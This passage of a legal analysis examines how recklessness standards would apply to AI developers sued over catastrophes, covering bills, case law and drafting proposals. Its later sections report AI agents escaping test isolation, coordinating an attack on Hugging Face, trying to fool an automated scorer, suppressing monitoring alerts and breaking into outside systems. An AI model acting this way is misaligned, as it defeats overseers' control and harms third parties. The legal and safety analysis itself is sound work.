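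The bill defines an error partly as false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Foreseeability, which helps the plaintiff in a negligence case, here helps bring the mistake within the immunity. A patient whose doctor relied on a foreseeably wrong answer could still sue the doctor, but would have to show something worse than carelessness to sue a qualifying developer.

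The RISE Act would rarely matter in a catastrophe. In the pathogen case, for example, the attacker was not a professional serving a client, and accurate instructions are not false or misleading. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Texas's HB 149, now in the state's business code as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), requires intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Some other provisions require "sole intent", for example to produce child pornography. A developer that also wanted to make money might argue that producing such material was not its sole intent.

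Only the Texas attorney general can sue for violations, and must first give the developer 60 days to fix the problem. A developer is also not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The statute presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of its prohibitions mentions reasonable care. The developer in the pathogen case would not be liable under the statute.

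The Texas law could still be challenged despite its strict intent requirement. A company that built a chatbot to persuade people to block a road in protest would be intentionally encouraging a crime. But under *Brandenburg*, the state could not punish that encouragement unless the company meant to produce imminent lawbreaking and was likely to succeed. The statute has no imminence requirement, though a court could read one into it based on its clause against interpretations that harm free speech.

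California's legislature passed an earlier catastrophe bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would also have prohibited releasing models that posed such a risk. The attorney general would have enforced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

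| Law or bill | State of mind | What it concerns | Who can sue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness defeats the immunity | Causing the critical harm | Victims, under existing law | Stalled in the Senate |
| Illinois SB 3261 | None for the release ban, which uses an objective test | Whether the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | Attorney general | Superseded by SB 315 |
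| Federal RISE Act | Recklessness or wilful misconduct defeats the immunity | The developer's acts or omissions | Victims, under existing law | In a Senate committee |
| Texas HB 149 | Intent, sometimes "sole intent" | The purpose of the AI system | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Negligence (failure to take reasonable care) | Preventing unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney general | Vetoed in 2024 |
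| California SB 53 | None for most duties; an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a false statement | Publishing, reporting and telling the truth about risk | Attorney general, for penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Publishing and reporting | Attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | The same duties, plus audits | Attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027; main duties start in 2028 |

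None of these laws makes a developer liable to victims for recklessly causing a catastrophe. Such a statute would be new, and no court has had to decide whether it would be constitutional.

### Whether free speech was the reason

Little evidence suggests that free speech motivated the sponsors who chose recklessness. Lummis argued that uncertainty about liability discourages investment. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) mentions innovation, transparency and professional autonomy but not speech, and the findings in her bill do not mention speech either. SB 3444 had no findings, and OpenAI publicly argued for it on the grounds of safety, access to the technology and consistent rules.

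Texas mentions free speech in its statute as a limit on how courts may interpret the law. In the statement of intent that the Texas Legislature published with the bill, the sponsor mentions public safety, individual rights and privacy but does not connect the intent requirement to chilling effects.

A state could still defend a recklessness law on free-speech grounds that its sponsors never raised, because a court would mainly examine what the law does. But under strict scrutiny, the state's defense would be stronger if it could show that legislators had considered how liability might make models refuse lawful questions, and had chosen recklessness to reduce that problem. A legislative record that discusses only investment would help much less.

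### How likely is a "substantial" risk?

Suppose a legislature creates liability for "reckless disregard of catastrophic risk", and a developer releases a new model after estimating that the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths. If the catastrophe happens, a court would have to decide whether the developer was reckless.

The developer was certainly aware of a risk, but the *Model Penal Code* requires the risk to be "substantial". A 0.1% probability is small, a sixth of the 0.6% chance of an attack in the earlier pathogen example. If "substantial" refers only to probability, the developer would probably win. Under libel law's stricter version of recklessness, it would win easily.

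Courts can consider the severity of a possible harm as well as its probability when deciding whether a risk is substantial. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a skier in Colorado sped down a slope out of control and killed a man. The lower courts dismissed the manslaughter charge because his skiing did not have a greater than 50% chance of killing someone. Colorado's Supreme Court reversed, holding that a risk well below 50% can be substantial and that the severity of the possible harm matters. It gave the example of a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial even though the chance is only about one in six.

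One way to include the size of the harm is to multiply it by its probability. The revolver causes one-sixth of a death on average. The developer's release causes 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 deaths on average, or 60 times as many. On this measure, even a 1 in 60,000 chance of killing 10,000 people would be as bad as pulling the trigger.

This calculation supports the families, but if courts relied on it alone, "substantial" would be far too easy to satisfy. A large airline or drug company may also expect its business to cause more than one-sixth of a death. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented attack from a 1 in 60,000 chance, so a court that multiplied the probability by the number of deaths would give great weight to the least reliable number in the case. It would do better to treat the size of the harm as a reason to take small probabilities seriously, and rely mainly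 on the requirement that the risk be unjustifiable.

A developer might also underestimate the risk. Suppose outside experts would have put it at 1 in 1,000, but the executives sincerely thought it was 1 in a billion. They were aware of a risk, though perhaps not a substantial one. The Code is better read as requiring a defendant to be aware of a risk of roughly the necessary size, but not to agree that the risk was unjustified. Otherwise an overconfident executive could never be reckless, because he would always think he had a good reason.

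SB 315 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". If another statute borrowed that definition and banned recklessly disregarding catastrophic risk, it could literally prohibit consciously disregarding a substantial risk that there was a foreseeable and material risk of mass death. Judges would probably simplify this, but they might disagree about whether a "material" risk can be smaller than a "substantial" one.

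### What makes a risk unjustifiable

If an operation is a patient's only chance of survival, a surgeon may perform it even though it will probably kill the patient. The risk is substantial, but taking it is not reckless. The developer would similarly argue that its model could speed up medical research and save more than 10 lives.

That argument compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but the engineer in the pathogen case recommended only a two-month delay. If the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, expected deaths would fall from 10 to 1. The developer would have to justify the nine additional expected deaths by what the public gained from having the model two months earlier. A cure the model helped to find five years later would count for little unless the delay also postponed it.

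Even so, the calculation might favour the developer. US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so preventing nine expected deaths is worth about $117 million. A leading AI company could plausibly lose more revenue than that in two months. But its lost revenue is a poor measure of the public's loss, since many customers would buy the model later or use a competitor's. And unlike the surgeon's patient, who agreed to the risk and stood to benefit from it, the people an attacker might infect had no say.

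Under the Code, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. If every leading developer released models with similar risks, a defendant could argue that it had not deviated at all. Negligence law does not treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unfit for a voyage because they lacked working radios, even though carrying radios was not yet standard practice. A jury could apply the same reasoning to AI developers, but it would probably be more reluctant to call an entire industry reckless than negligent.

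Under the Code, someone who considers a risk carefully and takes it anyway has still consciously disregarded it if it was unjustifiable. A developer that studied the danger and built a filter can therefore still be reckless. Otherwise, a company could protect itself merely by deliberating before every dangerous release. The filter is relevant because it reduced the risk, and because a company that spends heavily on safeguards is less likely to have grossly deviated from proper behaviour.

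SB 3444 would have left an Illinois court free to consider another definition of recklessness, from tort law. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a defendant is reckless if it meets two conditions. It must know of the danger, or know facts that would make the danger obvious to others in the same situation. It must also fail to take a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. This definition suits rare catastrophes fairly well because it sets no minimum probability. It also shifts attention from whether the company should have built the model at all to whether it skipped an easy precaution.

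### Which harm the developer must foresee

The developer could not have predicted who would attack or when, but recklessness does not normally require that. A driver who speeds through a crowded market is reckless about the pedestrian he hits, even though he had never seen her before. It should be enough that the developer was aware of the type of harm, here that someone might use its model to spread a deadly disease.

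The case is harder if the catastrophe is much larger than the developer expected. Suppose its tests suggested that the model could help someone poison a restaurant's customers, killing at most 20 people, but the attacker killed 300. SB 3444 removed the immunity only from developers that recklessly caused "the critical harms", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The developer could argue that it was reckless about 20 deaths but not about 100. The Code's causation rules favour the families, because a larger harm of the same kind can count as within the risk unless it came about too remotely or accidentally. But a court might decide that the legislature chose the threshold of 100 deliberately, and that the developer must have been reckless about harm on that scale.

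The developer would have a stronger defence if the harm were of a different kind from the one it knew about. If its model shut down a power grid, for example, the memo about pathogens would prove little. A statute that lists several kinds of catastrophe, as SB 315 does, would leave it unclear whether recklessness about one is enough when another happens.

Most of these difficulties do not arise for the developer that estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pathogen killing 10,000 people before that disaster occurred. The result depends mainly on which definition of recklessness applies.

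| Definition of recklessness | What the families must show about the risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Libel law's version, applied to the catastrophe | The developer thought a catastrophe was probable | Not reckless |
| *Model Penal Code*, with "substantial" meaning probability alone | A 0.1% chance is substantial | Probably not reckless |
| *Model Penal Code*, taking the size of the harm into account | The risk was serious, and releasing the model was unjustified and a gross deviation | Could go either way, depending on the reasons for the release |
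| Third Restatement of Torts | The developer skipped a precaution that cost very little compared with the danger | Reckless if a cheap repair was available, less clear if the only remedy was a long delay |

When a bill uses "recklessly" without defining it, as SB 3444 does, the judge in the first case has to choose a definition after the deaths have occurred.

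## Proving what an AI company knew

A company has no mind, so however a judge defines recklessness, someone at the company must have been aware of something. That is not hard to show in the pathogen case, because the executives who approved the release had read the engineer's memo. If her manager had not passed the memo on, the executives would have released the model without knowing about the danger, and the engineer, who did know, would not have been the one who released it.

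### Combining what employees know

A company is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts also treat it as knowing facts that employees learn about matters within their duties, so in many civil disputes the company would "know" about the pathogen results as soon as the engineer did. That may not be enough to prove recklessness, which requires someone to be aware of a risk and go ahead anyway. The families might best prove recklessness through the manager who held back the memo, if he had a duty to pass it on and knew what could happen if he didn't.

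Some rules require fault by someone more senior. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a company is generally guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. *Sullivan* similarly held that the newspaper's files did not prove what the people responsible for the advertisement knew.

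*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for a rule that makes a company's knowledge easier to prove. On 31 occasions, a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report these withdrawals, but it did not. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

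Other courts have been sceptical. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a verdict against the contractor SAIC for knowingly making false claims to the government, because the jury had heard a similar instruction. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), argued that even *Bank of New England* was really about a bank that had avoided learning the truth.

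The doctrine is also harder to apply to recklessness than to knowledge. Suppose one team knows that the filter misses disguised requests, another knows that the model's laboratory advice works, and a third has noticed a user asking odd questions about viruses. Together these facts are alarming, but no one at the company knows all three. The company may well be negligent for not having its teams share what they know. But to call it reckless, a court would have to say that it consciously disregarded a danger that no person had thought of.

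### What a company's records can prove

Evaluations before release are usually the best evidence that a developer was aware of a risk, because they record the date, the result and who received it. They can also protect a developer, since one that tested seriously and found nothing had good reason not to worry.

Incident logs are less straightforward evidence of knowledge, because a company can store a record for months before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. An automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a batch that contained a fourth, from January. Staff identified that case in August, after they began collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic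 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Evidence of the January break-in existed for about seven months before Anthropic discovered it. *Bank of New England* treats a company as knowing what its employees collectively know, but this doesn't include data stored on their computers, so even under that rule Anthropic probably did not know about the break-in during those months. Whether it should have looked sooner is a question of negligence.

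Developers also publish their own assessments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" (misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A plaintiff's lawyer would cite the heading to show that the company knew of misalignment, while the company would cite it to show that it expected little harm. The report also acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Mark Walters treated ChatGPT's warnings about its mistakes as an admission of recklessness, and a plaintiff could try the same argument with this acknowledgement.

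A blog post about the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time. If the attacker in the pathogen case had obtained his instructions through a gap like that, a recklessness claim based on it would fail unless the families found somebody who knew about it. A negligence claim might still succeed, because Anthropic arguably should have noticed the gap in less than eleven months.

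A staff warning is the strongest evidence of what a company knew when it is specific and someone in charge received it. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company, and the state's complaint accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". To prove that, Florida will need to show which warnings reached Altman.

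Public resignations usually prove less about what a company knew. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, left in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". That opinion about the industry establishes little about any one decision. Robinson's testimony about what early drafts of the reports contained and who read them would be more useful. Jurors should also remember that large companies receive warnings about many disasters that never happen.

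If a company asks its lawyers to lead a sensitive investigation, attorney–client privilege generally prevents plaintiffs from obtaining what employees tell the lawyers, although it does not protect the underlying facts.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. By Hugging Face's account, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content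 the agents accessed was five datasets.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

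The facts that do not depend on California's allegations already support a fairly good negligence case. Wijk and colleagues understood that the agents shared a software repository not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI has acknowledged that the main model involved had reduced safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI also says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack days later. A reasonable company testing the hacking ability of thousands of agents would probably have watched them more closely.

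OpenAI could respond that its methods were normal, and Anthropic describes running such tests without the usual safeguards as standard practice. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company that follows its industry's custom can still be negligent.

Recklessness depends on what people at OpenAI knew before the attack, and the public record contains little about this. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning, not the employees' knowledge, and did not investigate earlier incidents during training. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether employees ignored the signs or missed them could decide a recklessness case, because they could only ignore signs they had seen, and missing them would be at most negligent.

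The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but this figure is also ambiguous. The incidents would be powerful evidence that the company consciously disregarded the danger if staff knew about most of them by June, but much weaker evidence of its state of mind in July if staff found them in a later review. The complaint itself alleges that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July. IBTimes UK also cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

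OpenAI knew about the danger in general, but that doesn't mean it knew this particular testing environment was unsafe. It had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and in February and March it took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside four leading companies could go rogue.

California may have a better recklessness argument about a smaller incident. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that capable agents can "work around technical controls", in a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so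 it could hardly deny being aware of the risk. It could still argue that it did not disregard the risk because it had tightened security after July, unless managers knew that an alert would not stop a run.

The July break-in looks like negligence on the evidence public in December 2026, and recklessness is possible but unproven. A catastrophe statute might also require recklessness about mass casualties, which recklessness about a computer break-in would not necessarily establish.

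The lawsuit may never establish what OpenAI knew. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which generally does not require intent. It is also suing for public nuisance, and in litigation over lead paint, California's courts required proof that manufacturers had promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous. That may be one reason the complaint uses the word "knowingly". The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named companies would owe $400,000 in total, though courts can count violations in other ways. California also wants an injunction and the surrender of profits, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

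### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They wrote for METR after reading only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but did not redact any of it.

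The review by itself does not show the negligence or recklessness that a damages suit requires. Nobody has suffered a catastrophe, and it is hard to argue that a company consciously disregarded a substantial risk when an independent critic agrees that the risk is low.

It could become much more important later. Suppose next year Anthropic uses the same methods to approve a far more capable model, and the model causes a disaster. The victims would point out that Anthropic had known since October that its reassuring conclusion depended mostly on its models' limits. That would be strong evidence of negligence but weaker evidence of recklessness, because knowing that a safety assessment may be unreliable is not quite the same as knowing that there is a substantial risk of harm. A jury might still infer recklessness if Anthropic had changed nothing.

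The victims could cite other warnings. METR (2026) had already told Anthropic in May that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic would reply that it had given METR extensive private data for the November review, and that a reckless company would not give its critics such access.

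### When not looking pays

Testing helps a developer find its system's dangers, but each alarming result is also evidence for a future plaintiff. Critics of mental-state requirements therefore object that these requirements reward companies for not testing. The law professor Wendy Wagner raised a similar concern about chemical companies in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She argued that they were often safer in court if they had never studied the long-term effects of their products, because victims needed that research to prove what had made them ill.

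Internet companies had a similar experience in the 1990s. One court held that CompuServe was not liable for a libel it had no reason to know about, but another treated Prodigy, a competitor, as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress passed section 230 partly so that the law would not penalise services for moderating what their users post.

AI companies may already feel some of this pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their account of the July attack might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting choices, but not their conclusions. The Associated Press reports that California cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents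 systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, but a cautious lawyer might advise companies against both.

The usual reply to the objection is wilful blindness. Under the current test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by its French competitor SEB. It had bought the fryer in a foreign market, so the fryer had no American patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The Court treated the company as having known about SEB's patent.

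A developer that cancelled a pathogen test because its engineers expected the model to fail would probably meet this definition. A developer that had never planned a test probably would not, because it took no deliberate action to avoid learning the result. A developer that thought there was a 10% chance of failure probably would not either, since 10% is not a high probability. The Court deliberately made the test more demanding than recklessness, so wilful blindness mainly helps plaintiffs when a statute requires *knowledge*.

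Under a recklessness statute, plaintiffs have a simpler reply. They need to prove that the company was aware of a risk, and a company can be aware of a risk without having measured it. If the previous model gave usable pathogen instructions, executives who release a stronger one without testing it are knowingly taking a risk. Unfortunately, this reply fails for new dangers, where testing is most valuable, because the company's staff may not have thought of them.

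A legislature can also require testing, so that developers can't choose to remain ignorant of their models' risks. But it is harder to ensure that the tests are good. The developer usually knows most about how its model might fail, and if it designs the evaluation, it can, consciously or not, choose one that the model will pass. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about Anthropic's methods show that even a long and apparently serious assessment can leave experts unsure whether it would catch a growing danger.

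### How often plaintiffs prove it

Libel suits provide the longest record of how plaintiffs fare when they have to prove what a defendant was thinking. University of Iowa researchers led by Randall Bezanson studied court decisions in libel cases from 1974 to 1984 and interviewed more than 150 plaintiffs. They found that about 10% of the plaintiffs who sued the media won in court.

Plaintiffs have probably succeeded less often since then. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021), cited figures showing that trials over media publications, including some privacy claims, fell from an average of 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2018. He also wrote that about one in ten jury awards now survives appeal, and suggested this may be partly because appeals courts re-examine the evidence of actual malice themselves.

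These numbers do not isolate the effect of the mental-state requirement. Some plaintiffs had weak claims, others lost because the statement was true or only an opinion, and trials have become rarer throughout American civil law. The figures also leave out most settlements. In 2023 Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a suit over false claims about the 2020 election, after Dominion obtained internal messages showing that hosts and executives doubted those claims. AI companies also put a great deal in writing, so plaintiffs who get access to their messages may do better than the average libel plaintiff.

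Juries may have trouble even with good evidence. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues gave members of the public short stories about a man who causes harm, and varied what he was thinking. The participants reliably distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but had much more difficulty telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. Even with definitions from the *Model Penal Code*, they correctly classified only about half of the knowing stories and about 40% of the reckless ones.

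Confusing knowledge with recklessness would matter a good deal under a statute that requires knowledge, but not under one that requires only recklessness. The participants had an easier task than real jurors, because the stories stated what was in John's mind. Jurors in an AI case would have to infer state of mind from emails, test results and the testimony of employees who have good reason to protect themselves.

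### What weak proof does to safety spending

Difficulties of proof also change how much a company has reason to spend on safety. Suppose a $20 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so for society the precaution is clearly worth its cost.

If victims can prove their case 60% of the time, the precaution saves the company only 60% of that amount, or $30 million, but is still worth buying. The break-even point is 40%. At 20%, the precaution saves only $10 million, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

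A company's behaviour changes the evidence against it, so treating the chance of proof as a fixed discount on liability is a simplification. A company that buys the precaution is also less likely to look reckless. If the chance of proof is 20% without the precaution and 5% with it, expected liability falls from $20 million to $2.5 million. That saves $17.5 million rather than $10 million, which is almost enough to pay for the precaution.

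Testing also affects the evidence, and not always helpfully. Suppose the company can discover the need for the precaution only by running a $1 million test. Suppose also that victims can prove recklessness 20% of the time if the company never ran the test, 60% if it ran the test and did nothing, and 5% if it fixed the problem. The table adds the company's spending to the damages it should expect to pay.

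| What the company does | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost under a recklessness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $100 million | $20 million |
| Tests and does nothing | $101 million | $61 million |
| Tests and buys the precaution | $71 million | $23.5 million |

Under strict liability, the company saves $29 million by testing and fixing the problem. Under the recklessness rule, not testing is its cheapest choice by $3.5 million. A fine for skipping the test would help, but Illinois can seek only $1 million for a first violation of its new AI law and $3 million for a later one, both less than that difference. If courts drew stronger inferences against companies that didn't test, and the chance of proof against them rose from 20% to 24%, testing and fixing would become slightly cheaper than not testing.

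These probabilities are invented, and real companies have other reasons to test, such as their reputation and their employees' consciences. Still, the calculation suggests that the worst problem with a recklessness rule may be the company that never learns of a risk, rather than the one that knows of it and ignores it.

### Doing without a state of mind

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid much of this difficulty by using objective standards. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they note that many rules, including some in free speech, copyright and criminal law, make liability depend on intent. Today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do, so these rules could in effect shield companies from liability when they use software for work people used to do. Walters faced this difficulty because nobody at OpenAI had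 heard the false story about him.

Ayres and Balkin think the people who design, deploy and use AI should be responsible for the risks it creates. The law could require them to take reasonable care or, in some cases, hold them strictly liable. Alternatively, it could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. On this view, the families in the pathogen case should ask whether the developer designed and tested its filter properly, and it would not matter who had read the memo.

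This argument is strongest for individual answers that no employee has seen. It is weaker for the decision to release a model, because people make that decision and leave records. It also faces a problem under *Counterman* if a court treats the model's answers as protected speech, because a rule that ignores what the developer knew is the kind that worried the majority in that case.

Gabriel Weil, who criticised the Illinois immunity bill, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that even a negligence standard is too weak. A jury can decide whether a developer skipped a known precaution, such as repairing a filter, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the developer should have done more research into making its models safe, or should have built the model at all. Strict liability leaves those decisions to the company and makes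 it pay if they turn out badly. Ignorance is also no defence under strict liability, as in the middle column of the table.

Weil recognises that even strict liability deters catastrophes too little, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets and insurance. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. The July break-in is the sort of case he has in mind. Hugging Face's losses may have been modest, but under his proposal a court could add damages to reflect the chance that similar agents would have caused a disaster.

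The proposal would be difficult to carry out. The Supreme Court treats how reprehensible a defendant's conduct was as the most important guide to whether a punitive award is constitutional, so a large award against a blameless company would be vulnerable. *Gertz* could be another obstacle if the award were for speech on a public matter. Someone would also have to estimate how close a break-in came to becoming a catastrophe. And because developers capture only part of the value their models create, making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful models. Weil's approach is easiest to defend for agents that break into computers, where the First Amendment is a weak objection, and hardest for a model that answers questions.

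## Drafting choices that make the requirement easier to enforce

A legislature that keeps a recklessness requirement can still make recklessness easier to prove. It can require developers to create the evidence, and it can tell courts what to conclude from it. Each provision of this kind also gives developers something new to challenge under the First Amendment. Redrafting a short model clause step by step shows how much a state would gain and risk each time. The first version is:

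> *A developer is liable for a catastrophe that its model causes or materially enables if the developer recklessly disregarded the risk of one.*

The statute can define "catastrophe" using the thresholds in the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The words "materially enables" stop a developer from arguing that only the attacker caused the deaths. The statute should also define recklessness, require courts to consider the size of a possible harm as well as its probability, and preserve victims' other claims.

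The families in the pathogen case could use this clause, because the executives had read the engineer's memo. They would probably lose if her manager had kept the memo to himself, or if nobody had run the tests.

### A duty to test

The second version therefore adds:

> *Before releasing a model, a developer must test whether it can materially help someone cause a catastrophe. The person who approves the release must read and sign the results.*

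The signature shows who knew about the results and when. A manager could no longer keep executives ignorant by withholding a memo, and an executive who signed the page would find it hard to deny having read it.

The penalty for skipping the tests has to be larger than what a company saves by skipping them. In the earlier example, a recklessness rule made not testing $3.5 million cheaper than testing and fixing the problem. A $5 million fine would reverse that, but the saving could be much larger for another model, so a percentage of the model's training cost would work better than a fixed sum. The state should also have some control over which tests satisfy the requirement.

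Developers could challenge the duty as compelled speech, because the First Amendment also limits laws that make people say things. xAI has used this argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The appeals judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

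Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). But the court held that the state probably cannot make companies report on the financial risks they face from climate change, because those reports require subjective predictions. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe an earlier case in which the same court blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks they pose to children. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments.

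The testing duty should require developers to report only test results, not predictions about risk. A statement such as "The model gave usable pathogen instructions in 3 of 1,000 disguised attempts" is mostly factual, although an expert has to judge what is usable. If a developer signed a prediction such as "The risk of a catastrophe is substantial", that would be strong evidence for the families' case, but the state would have more trouble defending a law that required developers to make such predictions.

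The model clause also does not require developers to publish anything. A court might well treat an internal record as ordinary bookkeeping, but that is not certain. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement to hand over donor lists even though the lists went only to the state.

### Knowledge triggered by notice

Tests before release will miss some dangers. Suppose that a month after the release, an outside researcher finds a new way to get past the filter and e-mails the company. The third version adds:

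> *If a developer receives a signed report that its model gives such help, with enough detail to reproduce the result, a court must treat the developer as aware of what the report describes seven days later.*

The researcher's e-mail would give the developer knowledge of this particular flaw, and the families would not have to find out who opened the e-mail. They would still have to prove that the risk was substantial and that the developer had no good reason to leave the flaw unfixed.

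U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the obvious model for this rule. It lets people ask a website or app to remove an intimate image of them published without their consent. They must sign the request, help the platform find the image, state in good faith that they did not consent, and provide contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this removal requirement in May 2026, with fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

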